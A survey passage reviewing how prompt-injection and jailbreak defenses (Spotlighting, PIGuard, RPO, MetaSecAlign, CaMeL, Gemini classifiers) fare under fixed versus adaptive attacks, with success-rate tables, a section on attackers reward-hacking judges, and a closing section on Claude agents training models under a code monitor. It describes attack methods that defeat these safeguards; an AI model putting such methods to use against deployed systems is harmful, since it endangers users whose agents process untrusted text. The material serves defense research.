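GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is the clearest example of what a fixed attack can miss. The template never worked on it, even with no defense added, so every defense tested on GPT-5 Mini with the template would have had a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded on the same undefended model 75% of the time.

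The template's 1% success rate against Spotlighting appears in only one cell, where the main model is MetaSecAlign. Without Spotlighting, the template succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% is therefore mostly due to MetaSecAlign's training.

Some defenses did reduce the search attack's success. Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, and PIGuard lowered it by at least 26 points on all four models. With 80 scenarios, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so these drops are probably real, though smaller differences in the table may be noise. With PIGuard, however, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced the work the system could do, but their own figures show almost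 no loss for PromptGuard, which also stopped almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per scenario, would also give a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. That seems likely given how much their results vary from run to run, but they present it as a belief, not a measurement.

### A defense written by an optimizer

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) matters more than the others for automated defense design, because a program wrote it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, set out to find 20 tokens that a provider could add after every user's request to make the model refuse harmful ones. The tokens don't need to mean anything to a person. The program solves roughly this problem for the suffix s:

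min over s of the average, over harmful requests x, of [ −log p(refusal | a\*(x) + s) ]

Here a\* is the attack in a chosen set that makes a harmful answer most likely given the current suffix. The objective is the same as in adversarial training, except that the program adjusts 20 tokens instead of the model's weights.

The set contained three attacks: GCG, which searches for token swaps using gradients; PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request; and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. The program optimized the suffix by hill-climbing. At each step it tried many single-token replacements and kept the one that made refusals most likely. Every 50 steps it generated new GCG and PAIR prompts against the current suffix, then chose the most damaging attack again. It ran for 500 steps on 25 harmful requests, using Llama-2-7B.

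On JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests that comes with the same three attacks, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 50% to 6%, and GCG's fell to 0% on all six models tested. The 0% on Llama-2-7B is weaker evidence for the defense, since the three attacks had succeeded on only 4%, 2% and 0% of requests without it. On Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, the handwritten jailbreaks' success rate fell only from 79% to 70%.

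Zhou and colleagues also tried six attacks on HarmBench, four of which they had not used in tuning. The average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. The new attacks can't fully explain the small drop, because the success rate of PAIR, which the program had tuned against, fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. HarmBench uses different requests and a different judge, so the defense cut PAIR's success by less than 3 points there, after cutting it by 44 in the other test. The 2024 paper already contained good evidence that the 6% wouldn't carry over.

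They tested the finished suffix against an attacker who knew it. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, and on Llama-2-7B both stayed at 0%. However, this test used only PAIR and GCG, the two attacks that the program had regenerated throughout tuning.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench requests with gradients and with reinforcement learning, reporting success rates of 96% and 98%, respectively. Their gradient attack followed the original published version of GCG. The 2024 and 2025 tests used different requests and probably different amounts of effort, so it's hard to say exactly why GCG failed in the first and worked in the second. A 0% success rate for a named attack evidently applies only to the particular runs tested.

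Zhou and colleagues had offered a mathematical guarantee too. If n is the number of tuning requests and p is the chance that a new attacker is stronger than the ones in the tuning set, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ:

reduction in ASR against the new attacker ≥ reduction seen in tuning − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) + n·p

With 25 requests and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.24, so chance alone could account for 24 percentage points. The last term seems to have the wrong sign, because Zhou and colleagues explain that protection may get worse as p rises, while the printed formula gives a stronger guarantee against stronger attackers. With a minus sign, the term would cancel the whole guarantee once p reached 4%. Either way, the theorem provides no reassurance against attackers much stronger than the tuning set, such as Nasr and colleagues.

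Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that RPO usually doesn't give full robustness and that their work might lead to attacks that break it. They recommended tuning on a wider variety of attacks, which is a reasonable response to the HarmBench results, but the designer still has to guess which attacks are missing.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 AgentDojo scenarios, each combining a defense, a model and a task. In every scenario, at least one human attacker succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), using up to 800 queries.

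The comparison favors the humans, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the program had one run with no restart. If the program had an independent 69% chance of success per run on every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two succeeded in fewer. The participants didn't spend equal effort on every scenario. Overall, a skilled person and the search program performed about equally well in 2025, and a large group of people did better than both.

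The competition's success rates per submission were far lower. On GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, between 0.4% and 0.9% of submissions worked, depending on how much the model reasoned before answering. Rates this low do not show that a defense is robust, because even at 0.4% per try, 800 independent tries would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues published 30 pairs of rates for defended and undefended systems, covering five defenses, and the defended system did worse by this measure in 17 of them. For PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with the defense. A filter that only blocks text can't make the model behind it easier to fool, so the difference must come from who attacked which version and how. The prize rules may have contributed, since they rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked. These rates show that people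 got through, but they are a poor measure of how much a defense helps.

Testing with human attackers also takes time and money. Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic developers spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, and that they release code and a simple interface so others can attack it too. An AI agent that rewrites a defense every few minutes can't wait for a human attack competition after each change, so the human test has to come at the end or at selected points.

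### When the judge is wrong

An attacker that learns from a score will also learn to exploit mistakes in the score, which engineers call reward hacking. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker could choose both the phrase that the model was supposed to output and the text around it, and it soon discovered that repeating a phrase many times makes a language model likely to echo it. This raised the score but proved nothing about StruQ, because models echo repeated phrases anyway.

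Nasr and colleagues warn that the classifiers researchers use to label harmful answers have the same weakness, since they are machine-learning models that an attacker can fool. This matters for their own results against RPO and Circuit Breakers, where the reinforcement-learning attacker's reward included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier. The attacker could therefore be rewarded for answers that the classifier wrongly labeled harmful. The AgentDojo results are more reliable because the benchmark checks whether the model carried out the planted task, such as sending a particular e-mail. Even that check sometimes failed during the competition, and the organizers had human judges decide appeals.

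A simple text match can be wrong as well. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined SEP, a prompt-injection benchmark that counts an attack as successful if a specific word appears in the reply, even inside another word, as "cat" does in "indicate". They read 1,024 replies from adaptive attacks and found that the official rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes. They replaced it with nine verdicts from three language models, all of which had to agree, and the new rule made no mistakes on the same replies. The sample is a bit small for a claim of perfect accuracy, but the new rule is clearly better.

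These errors inflate the attacker's success rate, but a broken test set-up can also lower it. *Heads of Security* examines the evaluation code for SecAlign, the family of defenses that MetaSecAlign belongs to. That code gives an attack success rate of 0.5% on InjecAgent, but it puts the descriptions of the model's tools in the section reserved for untrusted text, which affects the model's ability to call tools at all. The undefended model also gave 203 unusable replies, most of them repetitions. Counting such replies as failed attacks makes a model look safer than it is.

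### Objections, and a reply from two defenses' developers

The twelve rates don't form a ranking because they measure different things. Data Sentinel's "over 80%" is the accuracy of a redirected model, Circuit Breakers' 100% is a share of harmful requests, and MetaSecAlign's 96% is a share of simulated office scenarios. The rows of the AgentDojo table are more comparable because they share a benchmark and a search method, but Nasr and colleagues left out some planted tasks for Protect AI. The MELON row also probably comes from the attacker who had read the paper, since its figure for Llama matches that attacker's result.

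Nasr and colleagues picked an attack method for each defense and put no limit on computing, which is open to criticism. They respond that testing a language-model defense resembles computer security, where experts write an attack for each system, more than image research, which has standard strong attacks. A better justification is that they used the same search program against eight defenses without tuning its settings, and where it succeeded it was often quick. The median number of queries was 13 for undefended Gemini and at most 110 for any combination in the table. Training slowed the attacker somewhat, from a median of 14 queries on Llama to 37 on MetaSecAlign, a modified version of the same model, but this difference matters little to someone who can send a few dozen queries.

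A more serious limitation is that the search program had access to the user's task and to the model's replies after every attempt. A real attacker who hides instructions in a web page may not know what the visitor's assistant is doing and may never learn whether the attack worked, though he could practice on his own copy of the system if he can get one. The rates therefore apply to a well-informed attacker. That is the right test for a claim of robustness, but it overstates the danger from someone who plants text without that information.

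The choice of defenses also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues skipped designs in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any outside text. A planted instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so in most of their scenarios the attack would have failed automatically. They object that such designs suit only some tasks and reduce what the system can do. Still, the twelve failures are evidence only about defenses that use prompts, training, filters or hidden checks.

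Other researchers have since attacked some of the same defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants raised attack success on Data Sentinel and MELON, among others. For MetaSecAlign, the measured rate varies widely with the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks succeeded against it an average of 12.5% of the time on one small model and 5.0% on another. But by the paper's figures, the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time on those models with no defense, so they were a weak test of MetaSecAlign. *PISmith* (2026) found that older search methods averaged between 11% and 21% on an 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, while its own trained attacker did far better. All of these attacks react to the defense, so readers can't judge how strong an attack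 was from the word "adaptive" alone.

The developers of StruQ and MetaSecAlign accept the result. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both defenses and co-wrote *SecPO* with Chawin Sitawarin, who helped develop StruQ and later ran the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. Chen and colleagues agree that adaptive attacks beat MetaSecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they attribute this to two problems with its training. The training used weak, fixed injections. It also penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior on text containing injections, which partly reinforced the behavior it was supposed to remove, because the original model obeyed injections. Their new method instead compares the model with how the original would have answered without the injection.

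They repeated the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model. Sitawarin confirmed the set-up, so the comparison with 2025 is fairly safe. The undefended model failed in 65 scenarios (81.3%), and the model with MetaSecAlign's training failed in 63 (78.8%). Under AgentDojo's fixed attack, the same two models had failed 26.9% and 2.2% of the time. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have seen a twelvefold improvement, but under the search attack the trained model failed in only two fewer scenarios.

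With the new method and training on much stronger injections, the search attack succeeded in 7 of 80 scenarios (8.8%). Chen and colleagues generated those injections with an automated search against a small Llama model, then trained the larger Qwen model on the saved list. This complicates the lesson that Nasr and colleagues took from image research, that training on attacks computed in advance fails. A fixed list of strong attacks apparently protects much better than a fixed template, at least against the attacks tried so far. However, the 8.8% comes from the defense's own developers, who ran the search attack with its 2025 settings and didn't adapt it to their new training method.

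## Prompt-injection defenses tested with fixed and with adaptive attackers

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rises from 2% under a fixed template to 96% under a search attack. The search attack produces better injections, which would also succeed more often against an undefended model, and it adapts to the defense. To measure the effect of adaptation alone, an experimenter has to keep the model, defense, tasks and attack method the same and change only what the attacker learns from.

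### Eight defenses for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison. It tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the simulation, a user whose passport number appears earlier in the conversation asks the assistant to summarize a meeting invitation. The invitation contains planted instructions, and the attack succeeds if the model copies the correct number into the shared calendar event, where the attacker can read it.

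The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so one planted text has to work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic conversations, tuned the attacks on some and measured success on others.

The tests used three attack methods. In the actor-critic attack, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP also rewrites candidates and discards the poor ones, but it uses only the target's replies.

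In the fixed test, each attack method tuned its injections against Gemini with no defense, and Shi and colleagues then turned the defense on. In the adaptive test, each method tuned its injections with the defense already on. The table gives the success rate of each method's best injection in the fixed test, then in the adaptive test. With no defense, the three methods succeeded 97%, 99% and 100% of the time.

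| Defense | Actor-critic | Beam search | TAP | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (flags improbable text) | 65% → 75% | 98% → 68% | 100% → 62% | 100% |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 46% → 60% | 34% → 67% | 68% → 98% | 98% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 53% → 31% | 18% → 5% | 77% → 95% | 95% |
| Spotlighting | 18% → 82% | 13% → 65% | 75% → 82% | 82% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68% → 5% | 0% → 15% | 38% → 11% | 68% |
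| Self-reflection (the model checks its own response) | 44% → 55% | 21% → 66% | 18% → 26% | 66% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 6% → 8% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 11% | 11% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 3% | 3% |

Spotlighting appears effective when tested only with actor-critic or beam-search injections made for the undefended model, but not once those methods can adapt to it. TAP's injections succeeded 75% of the time without adapting, so a fixed test with all three methods would have given nearly the right answer. These fixed injections were much stronger than AgentDojo's template because a search had tuned them on the same model.

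The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one in 8 of the 24 comparisons. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give the attack's search a noisy signal without making the model any safer, as hidden gradients did in image classifiers. An attacker can always reuse the fixed injections, so the highest success rate is the one to judge a defense by. Reporting only the adaptive runs would make the classifier that reads the retrieved text look decent, with a 15% attack success rate, but injections tuned without any knowledge of it succeeded 68% of the time.

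*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, reports a more extreme case. It tested its defense against PISmith's trained attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims robustness only to fixed injections.

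Two defenses, the warning and the classifier at the bottom of the table, held up under all six tests. The warning tells the model, after it has read the invitation, not to expose the user's private information. The classifier sees the user's request and the model's response but not the retrieved text, so the attacker can influence it only through the response. Both defenses suit this test unusually well because the attacker wants one extra tool call that leaks one private fact. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers probably overfit to this simple setting, and point out that users may want the assistant to share private data with someone they trust.

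### What fine-tuning added

Google also trained the model itself. Shi and colleagues collected successful injections from the three methods, had a model generate many thousands of variations, and paired them with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. Google used these examples, along with reinforcement learning, in developing Gemini 2.5.

A fixed test suggested that the training had largely worked. On 1,799 prompts with injections tuned against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used five tools that the training had left out. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool.

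| Attack | E-mail: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, but beam search accounts for more than half of it. An attacker free to choose would use TAP, which still worked about half the time through e-mail and almost always through the calendar. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

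The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably helped attacks written in ordinary language. The results may also overstate the benefit of the training, because the same three methods produced both the training and test injections. As evidence that the training did no harm, they cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public chatbot leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. A comparison with the same model without the training would have been more convincing.

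Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had left the rate at 10.8%, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning, which is one paragraph in the prompt.

Later Gemini models still fail adaptive tests fairly often. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites Google's finding that an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to a single technique, turn injection, succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker should have done at least as well, so it evidently hadn't explored turn injection properly.

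### Optimized injections against small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on two small agents and bypassed all of them. One agent used Vicuna-7B with a prompt explaining how to call tools, and the other used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to call them. They used 100 test cases from InjecAgent. Half try to cause direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half try to steal data.

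Three of the defenses detect injections: a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, and a perplexity filter. Four change the input by warning the model, putting delimiters around outside text, repeating the user's request, or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth fine-tunes the model on injections that had failed against it.

| Agent | No defense, original injections | Defended, original injections | Defended, adaptive injections |
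|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | Lower for most defenses; 12% after fine-tuning | Over 50% for all eight |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | Under 9% | Over 50% for all six tested |

The attacker had the weights of the agent and the defense, and used gradients to find a string of tokens to add to each planted instruction. When the defense used a detector, the attacker optimized the string to fool both the agent and the detector. The trained classifier had flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

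Zhan and colleagues used a perplexity filter to catch the gibberish that gradient attacks tend to produce. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity found among the original injections, so it flagged none of them. When they switched to a gradient method that produces readable text, the filter flagged 1% of the output.

The Llama result is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems. The original injections came from a benchmark and rarely worked on that agent even with no defense, while the adaptive ones came from a search with full access to the weights. Much of the rise from under 9% to over 50% could come from using a stronger attack rather than from adapting to the defense, and only running the same search on the undefended agent could separate the two effects. The Vicuna result is easier to interpret. The fine-tuned model failed on 12% of the original cases, but on more than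 half once the attack was optimized against it.

Fine-tuning did make the search less efficient. The search is optimized to make the model begin its reply with words that would lead to the malicious tool call. After fine-tuning, the model often produced these words but then failed to complete the attack, so the final success rate was lower than for most of the other defenses. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how any of the eight defenses affected the model's performance on ordinary tasks, so their results don't show which one is best to use.

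### One round or fifteen

A tester can also keep the same attacker and change only how long it may continue. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), which appeared at ICML, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model rates the security of software vendors, and the attacker writes one answer in a vendor's questionnaire. The attack succeeds if that vendor scores at least 70. A program checks the result, so no judge model is involved.

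Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's replies and the checker's feedback after each one. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

Jain and colleagues saved the battles and then scored them as if they had stopped earlier. The columns name the defending model.

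| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have found no failures in two of the three models. After 15 rounds, Opus had failed in about one battle in 13 and Gemini in one in six, and the rates were still rising. Opus had a higher failure rate than GPT-5.4 after three rounds and a lower one after 15, though the final difference is well within what chance could produce. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which the later version of the paper revised.

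Fifteen rounds give the attacker more tries as well as more to learn from. If each round were an independent try at the first-round rate of 0.3%, attackers would succeed in about 5% of battles over 15 rounds instead of 11.4%. This calculation is weak evidence because the first-round rate is based on only three successes. Jain and colleagues ran a better test on three scenarios, giving all attackers up to 15 tries. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those who couldn't won none of 36. The sample is small, but in these scenarios nearly all the success came from learning from earlier attempts.

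They also built a fixed suite from the successful attacks, replaying the inputs from 62 winning battles unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the model they came from, and in 12% of trials on the other two. So even a suite of strong, adaptively found attacks becomes much less effective when the model changes. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

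Other benchmark choices also change the attack success rate. In a smaller experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut it from 57.4% to 31.5%, so the default set-up favors the attacker. Counting forbidden text anywhere in the reply, including inside refusals, raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. By that count, Opus fails in 15.2% of battles and GPT-5.4 in 10.8%, which reverses their order. Some of the extra successes are replies that repeat text the attacker supplied, which breaks the rule but reveals nothing new.

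### Attackers who know less

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information than Nasr and colleagues did. The attacker is told what kinds of defense exist but not which one is in use, and its only feedback is how often an injection succeeded. Each injection also has to work for several different user requests. A language model takes a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests possible reasons why they did well or badly, and writes a new one.

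On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five of the ten defenses tested kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attack got through four of those five. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%, well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured on other models. The gap may come from differences in the models as well as in what the attacker knew, but 28% is still a poor result for a filter with a perfect score on the fixed test.

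The gap is just as wide on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. Adaptive attacks with up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-5.5 did best on the fixed test, with about 5 failures against 21 for Claude Sonnet 5, but it did worse than Sonnet 5 after adaptation, failing on 65.23% of tasks against 30.66%.

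*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adapting the attack raised its success rate most where the fixed attack had done worst. Against SnapGuard, the rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on another. Against DeAction, it rose only from 70.4% to 74.1% on the first type. A defense can score well against a fixed attack partly because the attack suits it badly, and adaptation removes that advantage.

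### Limiting what planted text can cause

All the defenses above except one of AutoDojo's five try to get a model or a filter to recognize or ignore planted instructions, so their scores depend on which injections the tester tries. Another approach is to accept that some injection will fool the model and limit what can happen next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the defenses in the earlier sections, also co-wrote the paper.

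In CaMeL, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. An ordinary program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to pay the plumber's invoice in her inbox. The privileged model plans to fetch the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and make one payment. The invoice contains hidden instructions to forward all her e-mail to a stranger. The quarantined model might follow them, but it can't send anything, and the plan has no forwarding step. At worst, it can return a false account number. The program has recorded that this number came from an e-mail, so a policy that allows payments only to accounts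 she has approved will stop the payment.

For a user's request u and any planted text x, the design aims to ensure that

actions taken(u, x) ⊆ actions that the plan for u and the policy allow

Because the right-hand side doesn't contain x, rewording the injection can't enlarge the set of permitted actions. The claim therefore doesn't depend on a list of attacks.

The claim depends on the program and the policy being right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make plans hard to analyze in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where data can flow. A policy can also be too loose. If the user lets the assistant pay whatever account an invoice names, an attacker can put their own account on the invoice and the policy will allow the payment.

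The guarantee is also limited to actions and does not cover the truth of what the assistant tells the user. An injection can make the quarantined model summarize a bad review as a good one without breaking any rule about tools. This gap matters because in *BrowseSafe++*, adapted injections against Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to change its answer, and 7.90% of the time when they had to change something in an application.

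Adaptive tests of similar designs have mostly supported the approach. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applies policies to agents built on diffusion language models and tests them against an attacker who knows the defense and can make repeated queries. Under what it calls oracle policies, which presumably specify exactly what each task needs, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, while the same attacker broke the undefended agents. A prompt-based guardrail failed in three of the four groups. In AutoDojo, Progent, which also enforces rules outside the model, was the only one of the five defenses that still worked.

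Estimates differ on how much these designs reduce usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. With oracle policies, the diffusion agents were moderately less useful in three groups of tasks and somewhat more useful in the fourth.

A system that plans before it reads can't handle a request whose steps depend on what it reads, so some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave open. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message asked, such as completing a to-do list in an e-mail. For such a request, the system either refuses to act on the e-mail or lets the e-mail's author choose the actions. Ma and colleagues note that people's requests to agents typically leave at least some details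 open, so a strict policy will often interfere with ordinary use.

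## Claude agents that trained models against several jailbreak benchmarks at once

People designed nearly all the defenses described so far. A program did write the RPO suffix, but it could only swap 20 tokens. In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents much more freedom. The agents chose their own training methods and data, trained a small model, saw how it scored on several public benchmarks, and tried again. (This Chen is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Sizhe Chen who worked on MetaSecAlign.)

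The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the work came out of a fellowship program that Anthropic also ran. Chen and colleagues call the agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs. The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

The set-up resembles an earlier experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, where agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and got a score for each idea from a server. The newer study keeps the forum and the scores, but its agents look for a fix to a known failure.

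### One round of the search

Before each run, four agents running a smaller Claude model search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five Opus 4.8 agents then work in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, before there are any results.
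3. It submits its code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which can reject it.
4. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns a score for each benchmark and an overall score.
6. It posts the result and the code for the other agents to build on.

The next round starts a new session, so the agent keeps only what it wrote in a notes file. The monitor rejects code that uses benchmark data or trains on text from Claude or any larger model. Without the rule on training text, an agent could teach the small model to copy Claude's refusals.

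Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini as the target for jailbreaks and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B as the target for prompt injection. For each failure, they picked the model with the most room to improve. This makes progress easier to measure, but the same methods would probably gain less on a model that already resists most attacks.

Against jailbreaks, the agents mostly combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. Partway through the run, they switched from training on good answers to preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The training sets were small, with a median of about 900 examples for jailbreaks and 1,490 for prompt injection.

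Across all ten failures, 41% of the methods added jailbreak suffixes, injected instructions or false premises to their training inputs, and nearly all used some data built from templates. Chen and colleagues' breakdown lists no method that searches for new attacks against the model as it trains, which is what made adversarial training work for images. With half an hour per method, there was little time for such a search. In this respect the agents' methods look more like MetaSecAlign, which also trained on attacks prepared in advance.

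### The benchmarks

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed | HarmBench; JailbreakBench persona prompts; JailbreakBench PAIR prompts | Open-Prompt-Injection; Tensor Trust hijacking; Tensor Trust extraction |
| Held out | StrongREJECT | InjecAgent |

The three jailbreak tests that the agents optimized against disguise harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a role-play persona and a rewording. The JailbreakBench prompts are "artifacts", the stored output of attacks run earlier. Unlike PAIR itself, a stored PAIR prompt can't adapt to the model that receives it. Chen and colleagues required each benchmark to finish in roughly 30 minutes, which leaves little time to search for new suffixes. The HarmBench suffixes are therefore presumably stored as well.

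Open-Prompt-Injection hides a second task in the text the model is working on. Tensor Trust collects attacks people wrote for an online game, some to take over the model's behavior and others to extract a secret from it.

Each held-out benchmark had to test the same weakness as the benchmarks the Claude agents optimized against, but with different material. StrongREJECT uses a type of jailbreak that those benchmarks lack, and a different grading method. InjecAgent tests an agent that uses tools, which the injection benchmarks they optimized against don't do. The Claude agents couldn't read the held-out data because it belonged to a separate user account on the computer.

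The agents' instructions named each benchmark, gave the model's starting score and included a short hint about what would raise it. An agent that gets a separate score for each benchmark after every attempt can learn which kinds of training help on which benchmark without ever reading a test prompt. Chen and colleagues' argument that an agent never sees the test examples, "so it cannot overfit a benchmark", is therefore too strong. In a follow-up experiment where the agents tried to improve scores on only one benchmark, the gains mostly failed to carry over to others.

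### Headroom closed

Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The agents' progress on benchmark b is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that the trained model covers:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the headroom, 0.30 of the available 0.60. A negative value means training made the model worse.

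If the benchmark's score is one minus the attack success rate, the formula simplifies to

closed(b) = 1 − (ASR after training) / (ASR before training)

Headroom closed is a relative reduction. Cutting the attack success rate from 60% to 30% closes half the headroom, and so does cutting it from 6% to 3%. A reader who sees only the headroom figure can't tell how often attacks still succeed.

The evaluator combines the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the fraction of headroom a method closes on each one. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. If a method closes 0.7 of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary average is about 0.47, but its geometric mean is 0. A method that closes 0.4 on all three scores 0.4 and ranks higher. The agents therefore can't ignore a hard benchmark. A method also scores 0 if it makes results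 worse on any of the three.

The geometric mean is a better target than the first section's plain average of attack success rates, where six useless attacks could make a defense look stronger, but it still doesn't measure the worst case. On jailbreaks, the best method scored 0.67, so on its weakest of the three benchmarks it closed between 30% of the headroom (0.67³, if the other two results were perfect) and 67% (if all three were equal). A real attacker would choose the kind of attack that the training had helped with least.

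### How far the agents climbed

Chen and colleagues report that the agents closed 67% of the headroom on jailbreaks after trying 152 methods, and 79% on prompt injection after trying 151. Across the ten failures, the share closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

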